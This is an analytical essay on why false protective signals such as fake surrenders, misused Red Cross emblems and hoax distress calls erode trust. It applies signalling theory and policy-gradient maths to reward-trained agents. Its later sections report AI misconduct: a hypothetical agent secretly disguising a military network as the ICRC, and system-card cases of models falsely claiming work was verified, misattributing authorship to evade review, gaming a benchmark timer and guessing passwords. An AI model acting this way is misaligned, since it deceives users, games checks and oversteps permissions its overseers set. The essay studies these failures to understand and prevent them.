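During the Second World War, some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender to draw Allied troops into ambushes, and some wounded men used grenades to kill soldiers who came to help them. Stories of these tricks spread through the Allied armies. Many soldiers came to assume that any Japanese surrender was a trap, and Allied troops killed many men who were trying to give up. Far Outliers' *Rare Japanese Battlefield Surrenders* (2025) quotes a passage from James Holland and Al Murray's history *Victory '45*, which says that the Americans took only 216 prisoners from a force of 20,000 on Iwo Jima.

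Historians disagree about why surrender broke down as a signal in the Pacific war, and false surrenders may not have been the cause. Holland and Murray stress that Japanese commanders considered surrender unacceptable and preferred suicide. The Japanese army's 1941 battlefield code forbade soldiers to be taken alive, so many would have fought on however well the Allies treated prisoners. Niall Ferguson thinks the fear of being killed after surrendering deterred Japanese soldiers more than discipline or dishonour did. Allied troops also had reasons besides false surrenders to refuse to take prisoners, including anger at Japanese atrocities against captured troops. Porter's *Paper Bullets* lists Ferguson among several historians who have endorsed John Dower's account of the Pacific conflict as a "brutal race war". If racial hatred drove the killing, Allied soldiers would have shot many surrendering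 men even without any fake surrenders.

The threshold model suggests that these causes made each other worse. Because Japanese soldiers had learned to despise surrender, honest attempts were rare, so a few false ones could make up a large share of the total. Allied troops who expected a trick then shot men who meant to surrender, which gave other Japanese soldiers a good reason not to try. Nobody seems to have counted the false surrenders or the honest ones that failed, so we cannot say how close the false share came to any threshold or how much of the killing it explains.

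### How trust returns

On the simple model, trust should return once honest signals outnumber the false ones by enough. A receiver with b = 1 and c = 9 who remembers every flag equally needs nine honest flags to make up for each false one. After 90 honest flags and 11 false ones, ten more honest flags would make honouring them worthwhile again, but a receiver who shoots at every flag never learns that those ten were honest.

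In the Pacific, American commanders had to break this circle from their own side. From May 1944 they backed programmes that taught front-line troops how much intelligence prisoners could provide and why they should honour the leaflets promising safe surrender. In the model, this raised b and therefore the share of false surrenders that soldiers would tolerate. The number of prisoners increased, and soldiers who had watched Japanese troops surrender became more willing to take prisoners themselves. Japanese morale was also collapsing by then, so the programmes were only partly responsible.

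Trust in Pakistan's vaccinators began to return fairly soon. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell less among children born after mid-2012 than among those born in the year after the revelation. Around that time, vaccinators began to work with local religious leaders and to carry books and videos in which religious authorities said that vaccines were safe and permitted. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately. The CIA promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again only after American public health deans protested in January 2013, so the promise can hardly have started the recovery.

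Other betrayals have had longer effects. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and on French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa. They write that the resulting reluctance to seek medical care lasted for generations. One reason for the difference may be that those patients were harmed by real doctors, while most Pakistani parents had only heard about the ruse.

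Receivers may recover trust sooner if they never stop responding altogether. A capuchin that no longer flees from alarms near food but still looks around can find out when a predator is really there. Australia's jungle warfare school taught soldiers to shoot any surrendering Japanese soldier whose hands were closed. This brutal rule must have killed some honest men, but soldiers who accepted surrenders from men with open hands could still learn that some surrenders were genuine.

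## What keeps signals honest when senders could gain by lying?

Protective signals are easy to fake, yet receivers often keep believing them. Economists and biologists study this puzzle with signalling theory, a branch of game theory that compares what senders and receivers gain or lose. They usually ask whether honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

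### When words are enough

Cheap talk means messages that take no money or effort to send and don't bind anyone. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an invented job applicant, Sally, to show why such messages can still be worth believing. A firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can take her word. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able even if she isn't, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

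A white flag between enemies resembles the second case. A soldier who wants to surrender and a soldier planning an ambush both want the enemy to hold fire, so the enemy cannot tell them apart by the flag alone.

Often the two sides agree about some things and not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that senders can then be truthful, but only in broad terms. Suppose emergencies range evenly in severity from 0 to 1, rescuers want to match their effort to the severity, and every caller wants 0.1 more effort than that. Exact reports are useless, because callers would inflate them and rescuers would discount them, but two broad messages still work. Callers below 0.3 report a minor problem and receive an effort of 0.15, their group's average severity, while callers above 0.3 report a serious one and receive 0.65. A caller at 0.2 would like 0.3, which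 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he tells the truth. If callers wanted 0.25 more effort than rescuers did, these two messages would fail as well.

Cheap talk also always has an equilibrium in which receivers ignore every message, so senders have no reason to make their messages informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. It is more plausible in a war where soldiers shoot at every white flag, because nobody has a reason to raise one honestly.

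Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, but they still model a "ruthless economic Sally" who tells the truth only when it benefits her. A self-interested learning agent probably behaves more like her than most people do.

### Paying to be believed

The economist Michael Spence suggested that Sally could prove her ability by doing something that a less able person would find too hard to be worth doing. If studying is easier for able people, a firm can trust a degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a related proposal about animals, which biologists call the handicap principle. He argued that a peacock's train is a believable sign of strength because only a strong male can carry such a burden.

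Many biologists doubted the handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues describe the model in *Honest signalling made simple*. An animal's chance of survival is its quality raised to the power of its signal's strength. If a male of quality 0.9 doubles his signal from 1 to 2, his chance of survival falls from 90 to 81 percent, while for a male of quality 0.5 it falls from 50 to 25 percent. Weak males therefore lose more by exaggerating. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

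In 1991 John Maynard Smith reduced the idea to a simple game between relatives. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man as he lay dying. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use a version in which costs and benefits simply add up. The sender is either needy or healthy, and only the sender knows which. It can ask for help, which costs it c, or stay silent. The donor then decides whether to help. Help is worth a to a needy sender and a smaller amount, b, to a healthy one, and it costs the donor d. Because the two are related, each values the other's gains and losses at a fraction k of its own. (Here b and c do not have the meanings they had in the tolerance threshold.)

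Take a = 0.9, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5.

| What honesty requires | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The donor helps needy senders | ka > d | 0.45 > 0.3 |
| The donor refuses healthy senders | d > kb | 0.3 > 0.2 |
| Needy senders ask | c < a − kd | c < 0.75 |
| Healthy senders stay silent | c > b − kd | c > 0.25 |

The signal must therefore cost between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range healthy senders lie, and above it needy senders do not ask.

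A signal kept honest by the loss it imposes on senders can leave both sides worse off than if it had never evolved. Suppose half of all senders are needy and sending the signal takes just over 0.25 from the sender, the smallest loss that keeps it honest. Compared with a world where nobody helps, the sender gains about 0.25 on average and the donor about 0.0125. If there were no signals and the donor helped everyone, the sender would gain 0.5 and the donor 0.025. Quanta Magazine (2013) reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues identified this problem in 1997.

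*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the Sidney game for 500 rounds at a time. Most often, the senders learned not to signal, and the donors learned to help or to refuse whether or not they received a signal. This is weak evidence against signalling, because the sender's chance of being needy was set at either 0 or 1, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal.

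### Charging only the liars

In the Sidney game, every sender who signals bears the cost c, but only healthy senders need to be deterred. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructed cases in which honest signals have no cost even when the two sides' interests conflict. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) later proved the result generally.

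Their proof covers senders who can ask for any amount of help, z. Let ẑ be the amount the receiver would want to give if it knew the truth, and let B(z) be the benefit to the sender. A greedy sender would ask for more than ẑ. To stop this, Számadó and colleagues add a term T to the sender's benefit:

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The term with B′, the slope of the benefit, cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more. The squared term turns any small departure from ẑ into a loss, provided ε is greater than zero. An honest sender asks for exactly ẑ, so both terms vanish and only D remains. D is therefore what an honest sender loses or gains by signalling. It can be positive, negative or zero without affecting whether honesty is stable, because the sender is kept honest by the loss it would suffer if it cheated.

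The Sidney example shows the same thing more simply if the signal is free but any healthy sender caught using it is fined. A healthy sender gains b − kd = 0.25 by lying, so the fine deters lying if the probability of detection times the fine exceeds 0.25.

| Chance of catching a liar | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 25 |

A needy sender now keeps the full 0.75 it gains from help, but it would keep only 0.5 if signalling took 0.25 from every sender.

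Fines are less likely to deter lying when few liars are caught. If 10 percent are caught, the fine must be more than ten times what the liar gains. In the Sidney game, the payoffs are chances of survival, so no animal can lose more than 1, and a fine can work only if more than a quarter of liars are caught. People can pay only so much too, and few hoaxers could repay the full cost of a large search.

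A fine also must not deter honest senders. Suppose the fine is 2.6 and senders who need help expect a 30 percent chance of being fined by mistake. Their expected loss is 0.78, which is more than the help is worth, so they stay silent. A skipper who is unsure whether his trouble counts as distress might hesitate to call for the same reason.

### How much of the handicap idea survives

Számadó and colleagues want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Chisausky and colleagues agree that honest signals can be cost-free and that the principle is false as a universal rule. They defend a narrower claim, which they call the handicap hypothesis: some signals are honest because they would cost a liar more than an honest sender, though the honest sender also bears a substantial cost.

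Chisausky and colleagues argue that low-cost and high-cost honest signals differ only in how the cost rises. Honest senders bear almost no cost if it jumps at the point where a sender starts to exaggerate, but they do bear one if it climbs gradually, as in Grafen's model. Paper wasps are their example of the first kind. The wasps have facial markings that show how well they fight, and these probably cost very little to grow, but a weak wasp with the markings of a strong one suffers more aggression from other wasps.

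The two camps therefore agree that senders avoid cheating because of what they could lose by it. They disagree mainly about how much of Zahavi's idea still holds, and Chisausky and colleagues think only observation can settle which kinds of signal are common in nature.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the cost of honesty from the cost of cheating. In it, 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game for money. Senders were secretly of high or low quality, and all wanted the receiver to give them a prize of 1,200 forints. Receivers earned money by giving the prize to high-quality senders and refusing it to the others.

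In one set of games, both signals cost the same, and 49 percent of signals were honest. In another, the stronger signal cost every sender 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, and 56 percent were honest. In the third, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 more but high-quality senders only 200 more, and 71 percent were honest. Within each set, the experimenters also varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, used it free or received 100 forints for using it. This made no significant difference to honesty, which supports the view that the price of an honest signal matters less than the price of a false one.

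Even in the third set, receivers made the right choice only 58 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of low-quality senders were using the weak signal by the final rounds, so most had stopped trying to cheat. But only about 65 percent of high-quality senders used the strong signal that would have helped them. The students also had to work out what unfamiliar symbols meant, a problem that people who recognise a white flag do not have.

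### Keeping signals cheap for people in trouble

A fee for every mayday would deter some hoaxers, but also some crews in danger. Sending a signal may even be harder for people in need than for people who are pretending. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of a hungry nestling, which has more to gain by begging than a well-fed one but less energy to spare for it. In the Sidney example, a needy sender that would lose 0.8 by asking would stay silent, although help is worth more to it than to any healthy sender.

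False distress calls should therefore carry heavy penalties, while people in real trouble should face none for calling. The American penalties for hoaxers follow this pattern, but they work only if the authorities can find the caller. Prosecutors will have even more trouble reaching a soldier who fakes a surrender, at least while the war lasts.

Troops can instead ask for evidence that would hamper an ambusher but not a sincere soldier, such as coming out unarmed with open hands. A soldier who means to surrender loses little by doing this because he is giving up the fight anyway, while an ambusher loses his own chance to attack. The precaution fails if the ambusher's comrades are waiting to shoot from cover.

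*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) models a similar safeguard in bacteria. It simulates microbes that cooperate only when chemical signals show enough partners nearby. Cooperating unavoidably produced the signal, although cheats could also produce it without cooperating. Lying almost never benefited the cheats, even when faking the signal took very few resources. Coming out unarmed is likewise both a signal of surrender and part of surrendering. A red cross on a roof offers no such assurance, because someone can paint one on an ammunition store as easily as on a hospital.

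Repeated meetings can also deter lying. *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, a study of animal communication, uses a game model to show that signals that take little effort to send can evolve despite a conflict of interest if the same individuals keep meeting. A liar may then not be believed next time. This may restrain two armies that expect to negotiate again, but a yacht in distress and a passing cargo ship will probably never meet again.

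### Signals that are honest only some of the time

Suppose the Sidney signal costs 0.1, too little to stop healthy senders from lying, and nobody punishes lying. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) argues that communication can still settle into partial honesty, which Kane and Zollman call a hybrid equilibrium. In this equilibrium, needy senders always ask, some healthy senders also ask, and donors answer only some of the requests.

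Suppose 20 of 100 senders are needy. With the same values of a, b, d and k, donors are indifferent between helping and refusing when 40 percent of requests are genuine, so their tolerance threshold is 60 percent. The mixture settles where 30 of the 80 healthy senders lie, making 20 of the 50 requests genuine. Donors help 40 percent of those who ask, because a healthy sender then expects to gain 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 from lying, which equals what it loses by signalling. If more healthy senders lied, donors would help less and lying would bring a net loss, and the reverse would happen if fewer lied.

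Only eight of the 20 needy senders get help. If the signal cost 0.01 instead, 60 percent of signals would still be false, but donors would answer only 4 percent of requests. The share of false signals alone therefore cannot show how well a signal protects people. In this model, the number of unanswered genuine calls shows the damage.

Kane and Zollman also tested which kind of communication is more likely to evolve by giving simulated populations two signals, one burdensome enough to support full honesty and a less burdensome one that could support only the hybrid. The hybrid was more likely to evolve in the vast majority of 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game. The simulations left out mutation and chance, so they are only a rough guide to real animals. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner similarly found that full honesty was unlikely to emerge in Spence's education game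 and that partly honest mixtures were important. In *Communication without common interest*, a laboratory experiment with people, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) found that partial communication can occur when signals are not burdensome enough to align the two sides' interests.

Punishment may also reduce lying without eliminating it. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. Agents signalled their strength and sometimes fought, and losers gave up more of their resources if they had lied. The strongest agents took 75 percent from an honest loser and everything from a dishonest one. At the start, 85 percent of agents were liars, but after two million encounters lying had almost disappeared.

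When Clark and Kimbrough halved the penalties, the middle caste still became honest, but about a third of the top caste went on lying. They suggest that milder punishment allows a stable mixture of honesty and deceit. The evidence for stability is limited because lying in the top caste had been declining steadily and might have fallen further in a longer run. They also halved the agents' starting resources, their upkeep and what winners took from honest losers, so the milder punishment may not explain the whole difference. Still, liars were punished only if they lost, and the strongest agents could lose only to others of their own caste. An army that expects to win may likewise doubt that anyone will punish it for a false white flag.

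## Why does reward training find the false signal?

Signalling theory assumes that a sender lies when it benefits from lying. A reinforcement learner can end up lying for the same reason without calculating the benefit. It only has to try the false signal occasionally, meet a receiver that honours it, and earn more reward as a result.

### From a random try to a habit

In a hypothetical simulated battle, an agent under heavy fire can either retreat or raise a white flag and then shoot. Retreating earns nothing, while the false flag earns 5 points because the simulated enemy stops firing when it sees one. At first the agent raises the flag 1 percent of the time, only because exploration makes it try everything. In 1,000 battles it does so about ten times, and each time it scores 5 points more than usual.

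Policy gradients, a common family of training methods, turn such differences into changes in the network. Let p be the probability that the agent raises the false flag, and suppose that a single adjustable number, θ, controls it, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). On average, each update changes θ by

α × p(1 − p) × (score with the false flag − score with retreat)

where α sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1, the first update adds only about 0.005 to θ. But as p grows towards one half, the agent tries the flag more often and the updates get larger. After about 220 of them the agent fakes a surrender half the time, and after about 430 it does so 99 percent of the time.

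The formula does not take into account whether the flag is honest, so 5 points from a false flag have the same effect as 5 points from better aim would. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, makes this point about reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Training reinforces a cheat that satisfies the reward "just as it would reinforce a real solution".

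An agent can learn to exploit a truce flag without knowing what the flag means or that there is a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could pick up this habit without reasoning about how its work is scored.

Reward training does not always find the false signal. An agent cannot raise a flag if that is not one of its possible actions, and it gains nothing by raising one if its enemies shoot regardless. A language model has already learned from text what these signs do, so it depends less on chance to find the trick and may try it early and on purpose.

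### What the update leaves out

For a network with many adjustable numbers and an episode with many steps, the standard policy gradient is the average over episodes of

Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Gₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇log π is the direction in which to adjust the network to make that action more likely. Gₜ is the agent's own discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode. During training, the consequences of a false signal influence the policy only if they change Gₜ.

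| Effect of a false signal | Does it influence the update? |
|---|---|
| The agent's immediate gain | Yes |
| The agent's own later losses, if receivers react within the episode | Yes, but they count for less the later they come |
| The agent's own later losses, if receivers are fixed | No, because they never happen in training |
| The agent's own losses after the episode ends | No |
| Other senders' losses | No |

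Suppose other senders lose a total of 50 points from each false flag. If the reward included their losses, the difference in the earlier formula would be 5 − 50 = −45 instead of 5. The same ten experiments with the flag would then teach the agent to stop using it.

Adaptive receivers only partly solve the problem. Let φ stand for the adjustable numbers in the receivers' networks and J for the sender's expected reward, which depends on both θ and φ. The full effect of a change in the sender's behaviour is

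dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ)

The part that standard training uses, ∂J/∂θ, measures what the sender would gain against receivers as they are now. The product that follows it measures how the sender's behaviour changes what receivers learn, and how that in turn changes the sender's reward. Standard training drops this product when receivers learn between episodes. Faking still earns less reward later, once receivers have become distrustful, but the sender adapts to their distrust as something outside its control and has no incentive to prevent it. By the time the sender stops faking, honest senders may have lost their protection too.

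### When restraint pays the agent itself

If receivers do react within the episode, an agent that cares only about its own reward can still have a reason not to fake. Suppose false use gains it g once, and honest use is worth v in every later round. One false use cuts the agent's own chance of being honoured by δ from then on. The agent loses δv in the next round, which is worth δvγ now, then δvγ² in the round after that, and so on. These losses add up to δvγ/(1 − γ), so restraint pays if

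g < δvγ/(1 − γ)

With g = 5, v = 1 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99δ. Restraint therefore yields more reward if δ is above about 0.05, which means that one false signal lowers the agent's future credibility by more than about five percentage points. This threshold depends heavily on γ, which developers often choose for reasons unrelated to honesty.

| Discount factor γ | Cost to the agent of losing all trust | Smallest δ that deters faking |
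|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | None, because faking always pays |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.051 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.005 |

These figures assume that the agent will need the signal forever. If only 20 rounds remain and γ is 0.99, δ must exceed 0.28. If only five remain, the agent loses 4.9 points by losing all trust, less than the 5 it gains, so no amount of distrust can deter it.

A sender that receivers can recognise may well meet the condition. Suppose receivers always honoured its signals, but after catching it faking once, they honour them only half the time. With δ = 0.5, the sender loses 49.5 points, nearly ten times what it gained by faking.

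If the receivers cannot tell a thousand senders apart, they spread the same distrust evenly over all of them, and each sender's chance of being honoured falls by 0.0005. The one that cheated loses about 0.05 points and keeps almost all of its 5, while the other 999 lose about 49.5 points between them. An anonymous sender therefore has almost no reason of its own not to cheat, although the total damage is the same as before.

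The exception is near the tolerance threshold, where one more false signal might make receivers stop honouring everyone's signals. The sender of that signal would lose 99 points, but it would rarely know beforehand that its signal would be the decisive one. If one false signal in a thousand is decisive, the average loss is only about 0.1 points per false signal, and training responds to that average.

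Receivers who forgive also weaken the deterrent. If the loss of trust shrinks by a tenth each round, the agent's total loss becomes δvγ/(1 − 0.9γ), and δ must exceed 0.55 instead of 0.05. Restoring trust quickly helps honest senders, but it gives a selfish agent less reason to protect the signal.

Even when restraint earns more reward than faking, the agent may be slow to learn this. At δ = 0.06 and γ = 0.99, faking gains 5 points and loses 5.94, so restraint is better by 0.94. The gain is immediate, while the loss is spread over hundreds of rounds in which a few more honest signals fail than usual. If receivers normally honour nine signals in ten, chance alone typically changes the agent's total by about two points from one episode to the next, so the agent would need many episodes to detect a difference of 0.94.

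### A cyber-defence agent that poses as the Red Cross

Kwik and Wiese apply this reasoning to military computer networks in their December 2025 article for the Lieber Institute. In their scenario, a military gives an autonomous agent the goal of minimising successful cyberattacks and lets it explore ways to do so. The agent learns from records of past attacks, or from text on the internet, that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone. It already has tools for misleading intruders, such as decoys that imitate another organisation's computers. So it makes the network it defends look like the ICRC's, perhaps by putting up a fake website, although its operators did not ask for this and do not know about it. Law-abiding attackers turn away, and fewer attacks succeed.

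Kwik and Wiese argue that this could happen, but they trained no agent and report no case of one doing it. *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary from the Asser Institute, the research centre where Kwik works, says that they "theorise" about the possibility, but it also calls the scenario "a logical outcome of how current AI learns". The second description is too strong, because the outcome follows only if every step of the argument holds.

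An agent could easily learn that attackers leave the Red Cross alone, but the emblem may not be the reason. Relief organisations might have little on their networks that an enemy army wants. In that case, disguising a military network as the Red Cross would not reduce attacks on it, and the agent would discover this only by trying the disguise.

Whether the agent learns to use a false signal depends largely on where it tries one. Developers would probably train it against simulated attackers first. A simulated attacker stops at a red cross only if somebody has programmed it to, or if it runs on a model that has learned something about the law of war. Otherwise the disguise earns no reward, and training does not reinforce it. This is a serious gap in the scenario if the agent learns purely by trial and error in simulation. The gap is smaller if the agent keeps learning on a live network, or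 if it is a language model that acts on what it has read.

The agent also needs enough freedom to carry out the trick. Decoys usually draw attackers towards something worthless, but here the agent has to disguise the real network. It can probably do this if it can write its own web pages and change how its computers identify themselves, but probably not if it can only choose from a short list of approved decoys.

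The attacker's restraint is the most doubtful step. Kwik and Wiese assume a "law-abiding opponent", but many attackers don't obey the law. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, Matthew Smith of the University of Bonn similarly said that a proposed digital version of the emblem needs "buy-in from the aggressors" and will not work if they are unwilling to look for it. If only one attacker in ten looks for the emblem and respects it, the disguise can stop at most a tenth of attacks. The agent could still learn to use the disguise, because a small gain is enough when it has no drawback.

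Kwik and Wiese's argument about the reward is stronger. A count of successful attacks on one network does not include the harm to real Red Cross networks, which attackers may respect less after they discover the trick. Kwik and Wiese may overestimate the operators' ignorance. The Asser Institute points out that the agent could act before any human noticed, but this better explains why operators would miss the disguise in the first hour than why they would still miss it after weeks.

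The scenario is therefore most credible for an agent that runs on a language model, can use its tools freely, and defends a network against a state that mostly respects the law.

### Faked markers in software work

AI companies have documented models faking more ordinary markers that people rely on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a June report on how the company tested these language models, includes two examples from its employees' work.

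In one case, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks but never ran the report itself, then told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end". The user tried the report immediately and got an error. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not.

In the other, the model was trying to get a code change accepted. The change needed two approvals because an agent had written it, but would have needed only one if a human had. The model had previously saved a note to always name the user as the author. It followed the note, and a permission check blocked the attempt.

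In a third case, from April 2026, Anthropic tested how well an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could speed up a program that trains a language model. The model found a function that ran outside the timed part of the test and moved the real computation there. The timer then measured little more than the program looking up an answer, so the recorded speed was false. Anthropic's final scores excluded the runs in which it found such problems.

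Of these examples, an agent falsely naming a human as the author of its code is the closest to a false flag. Doing so takes no effort, and it claims a status that entitles the code to lighter review, much as a red cross entitles a lorry to pass unharmed. If agents did this often, reviewers would have to check all code more closely, including code that people had written. False reports of finished work do similar damage, because users who cannot rely on agents' reports have to check everything themselves.

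The cases also differ in important ways. The user with the broken report could test the claim in moments, while a soldier who sees a white flag has to risk his life to find out whether it is genuine. The model also misled the person it was working for, not an enemy or a stranger. It may just have been careless, since Anthropic lists that case as a failure to do an easy check. That would make it more like an accidental distress alert than perfidy. The timer is more like a fixed receiver, since the same trick would have worked on it any number of times if nobody had inspected the runs.

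None of these three cases proves that reward training caused the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, comes closer because it examines the training itself. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", and so for claiming a permission that nobody had given it. When Anthropic tested the model on other tasks with a login screen, the model tried to get a password every time. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks and removed them from future training. But every other released Claude model in the comparison behaved the same way, so the test cannot show how much this training run contributed.

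The same report suggests that models try to cheat often as they explore during training, which gives training plenty of cheating to reward. On one set of tasks, a classifier flagged Mythos 5.1 in roughly a fifth of training episodes for trying to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large family of coding tasks, such cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06 percent of episodes. If the developer closes the loopholes, an attempt to cheat earns nothing extra, so the training update has little to reinforce.

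Openly false reports are rare in training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's final account of its work clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18 percent of episodes, compared with 0.59 percent for the older Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. The classifier used to count these cases flagged only clear-cut ones, so the true rates are probably higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen because they tempt models to mislead. OpenAI says it improved its grading during reinforcement learning, but it also changed the pretraining text, so better grading may not explain the whole difference.

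A model's scores can improve without the model becoming more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders who reward finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The choice of documents made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A model like that might respect a truce flag when it expected a grader to penalise cheating, and fake one when it did not.

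Developers have a strong reason to correct models that falsely report finishing a task. A user who catches a false report knows which company's model produced it, so the company loses credibility and the user can switch to a competitor. A coastguard crew that answers a false mayday and finds no one in distress may not know whose agent sent it, so the developer could lose nothing.

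## What have learning agents done when false signals paid?

Given how reward training works, agents trained only on their own score should learn to mislead receivers who believe them, and receivers who also learn should come to believe them less. Researchers have tested both predictions with simulated robots, reinforcement learners and language models. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained agents with a truce flag, distress call or protected emblem they could misuse, so the evidence comes from other signals, such as a light near food or a promise to cooperate.

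### Robots with blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed groups of ten simulated robots in a three-metre-square arena. Food near one corner and poison near the opposite one both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it drove over the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, and the light had no meaning at the start.

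A robot that lit up beside the food could help the others find it. But it then risked losing its own chance to feed, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

A small neural network with 30 connections steered each robot. A simulated genome set the strength of each connection, and the robots did not learn during their lives. After every generation, the program bred new robots from the most successful fifth, with some random mutations. This is a cruder kind of trial and error than reinforcement learning, but it also favours whatever raises the score.

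Floreano and colleagues bred 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations under four treatments. The members of a colony were either identical copies or unrelated, and the program selected either the best individual robots or all the robots from the best colonies. The researchers ran each treatment 20 times from random starting genomes and compared it with a version in which the lights did not work.

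In three of the four treatments, working lights raised the colony's score. When colonies of identical robots competed with other colonies, the robots came to light up mainly near the food in 12 runs and mainly near the poison in the other eight. Colonies that signalled food scored higher on average (259.6 against 197.0), but no population in this treatment switched signals in the last 200 generations. Switching would have required a stage in which robots misunderstood each other's signals.

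The fourth treatment combined unrelated robots with individual selection. In every run, the robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots still moved towards blue light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that this trust was left over from an earlier stage. At first robots flashed at random, but those that found food stayed there, so more light came from the food than from elsewhere and following the light was useful. Flashing far from the food could then draw competitors away. In a separate experiment, robots forced to flash at random did learn to approach the light. In the main experiment, the attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, so the receivers may still have been adjusting when the experiment ended.

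Nobody rewarded these robots for deceiving each other. They could signal without penalty, their rivals responded to the signal, and each robot was scored only on its own performance. A reward-trained agent among strangers is in roughly the same position. Either making the robots identical or selecting whole colonies was enough to keep the light useful as a signal, which bears on how developers might train agents to be honest.

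### Why the lights kept some meaning

Two years later, three of the same researchers returned to the treatment that had gone wrong. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots got better at finding food and crowded around it with their lights flashing. It then fell steeply until about generation 46, as robots lit up less often overall and especially beside the food.

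The behaviour therefore looks partly like hiding true information and only partly like spreading false information. The result was much the same for the searching robots, because they could no longer learn much from a blue light about where to eat.

But the information never disappeared. Robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500, with an average response of 0.06, compared with 0.2 when the researchers made them flash at random. Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that hiding the food is only worthwhile if others follow the light.

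In an invented example, ten robots pass within sight of one that is feeding, and each one that joins it lowers its score by 2 points. Staying dark prevents an average loss of 10 points if half of the passing robots follow blue light, but only 1 point if one in 20 does. Selection against lighting up near the food therefore weakened as fewer robots followed blue light, until random mutations restored the behavior about as fast as selection removed it.

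The evidence for this mechanism is good but not uniform. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the link was statistically significant in only 11 of the 20 runs. In a further experiment, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, as expected under this explanation, but the light carried as much information as before because more robots were gathering there.

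Robots also varied widely around this average. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never lit up near food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light altogether. Receivers faced a mix of honest and secretive senders, as in the partly honest equilibria of signalling theory.

Faking a white flag also gains less as fewer soldiers honour it, so it should become less attractive as trust falls. This may stop a signal from losing all its value, but it does not restore lost trust. The robots could also tolerate a lot of deception, because a misleading light wasted only a little of their time. Soldiers who risk an ambush may stop honouring flags altogether long before faking stops being worthwhile.

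### One selfish agent in a trusting team

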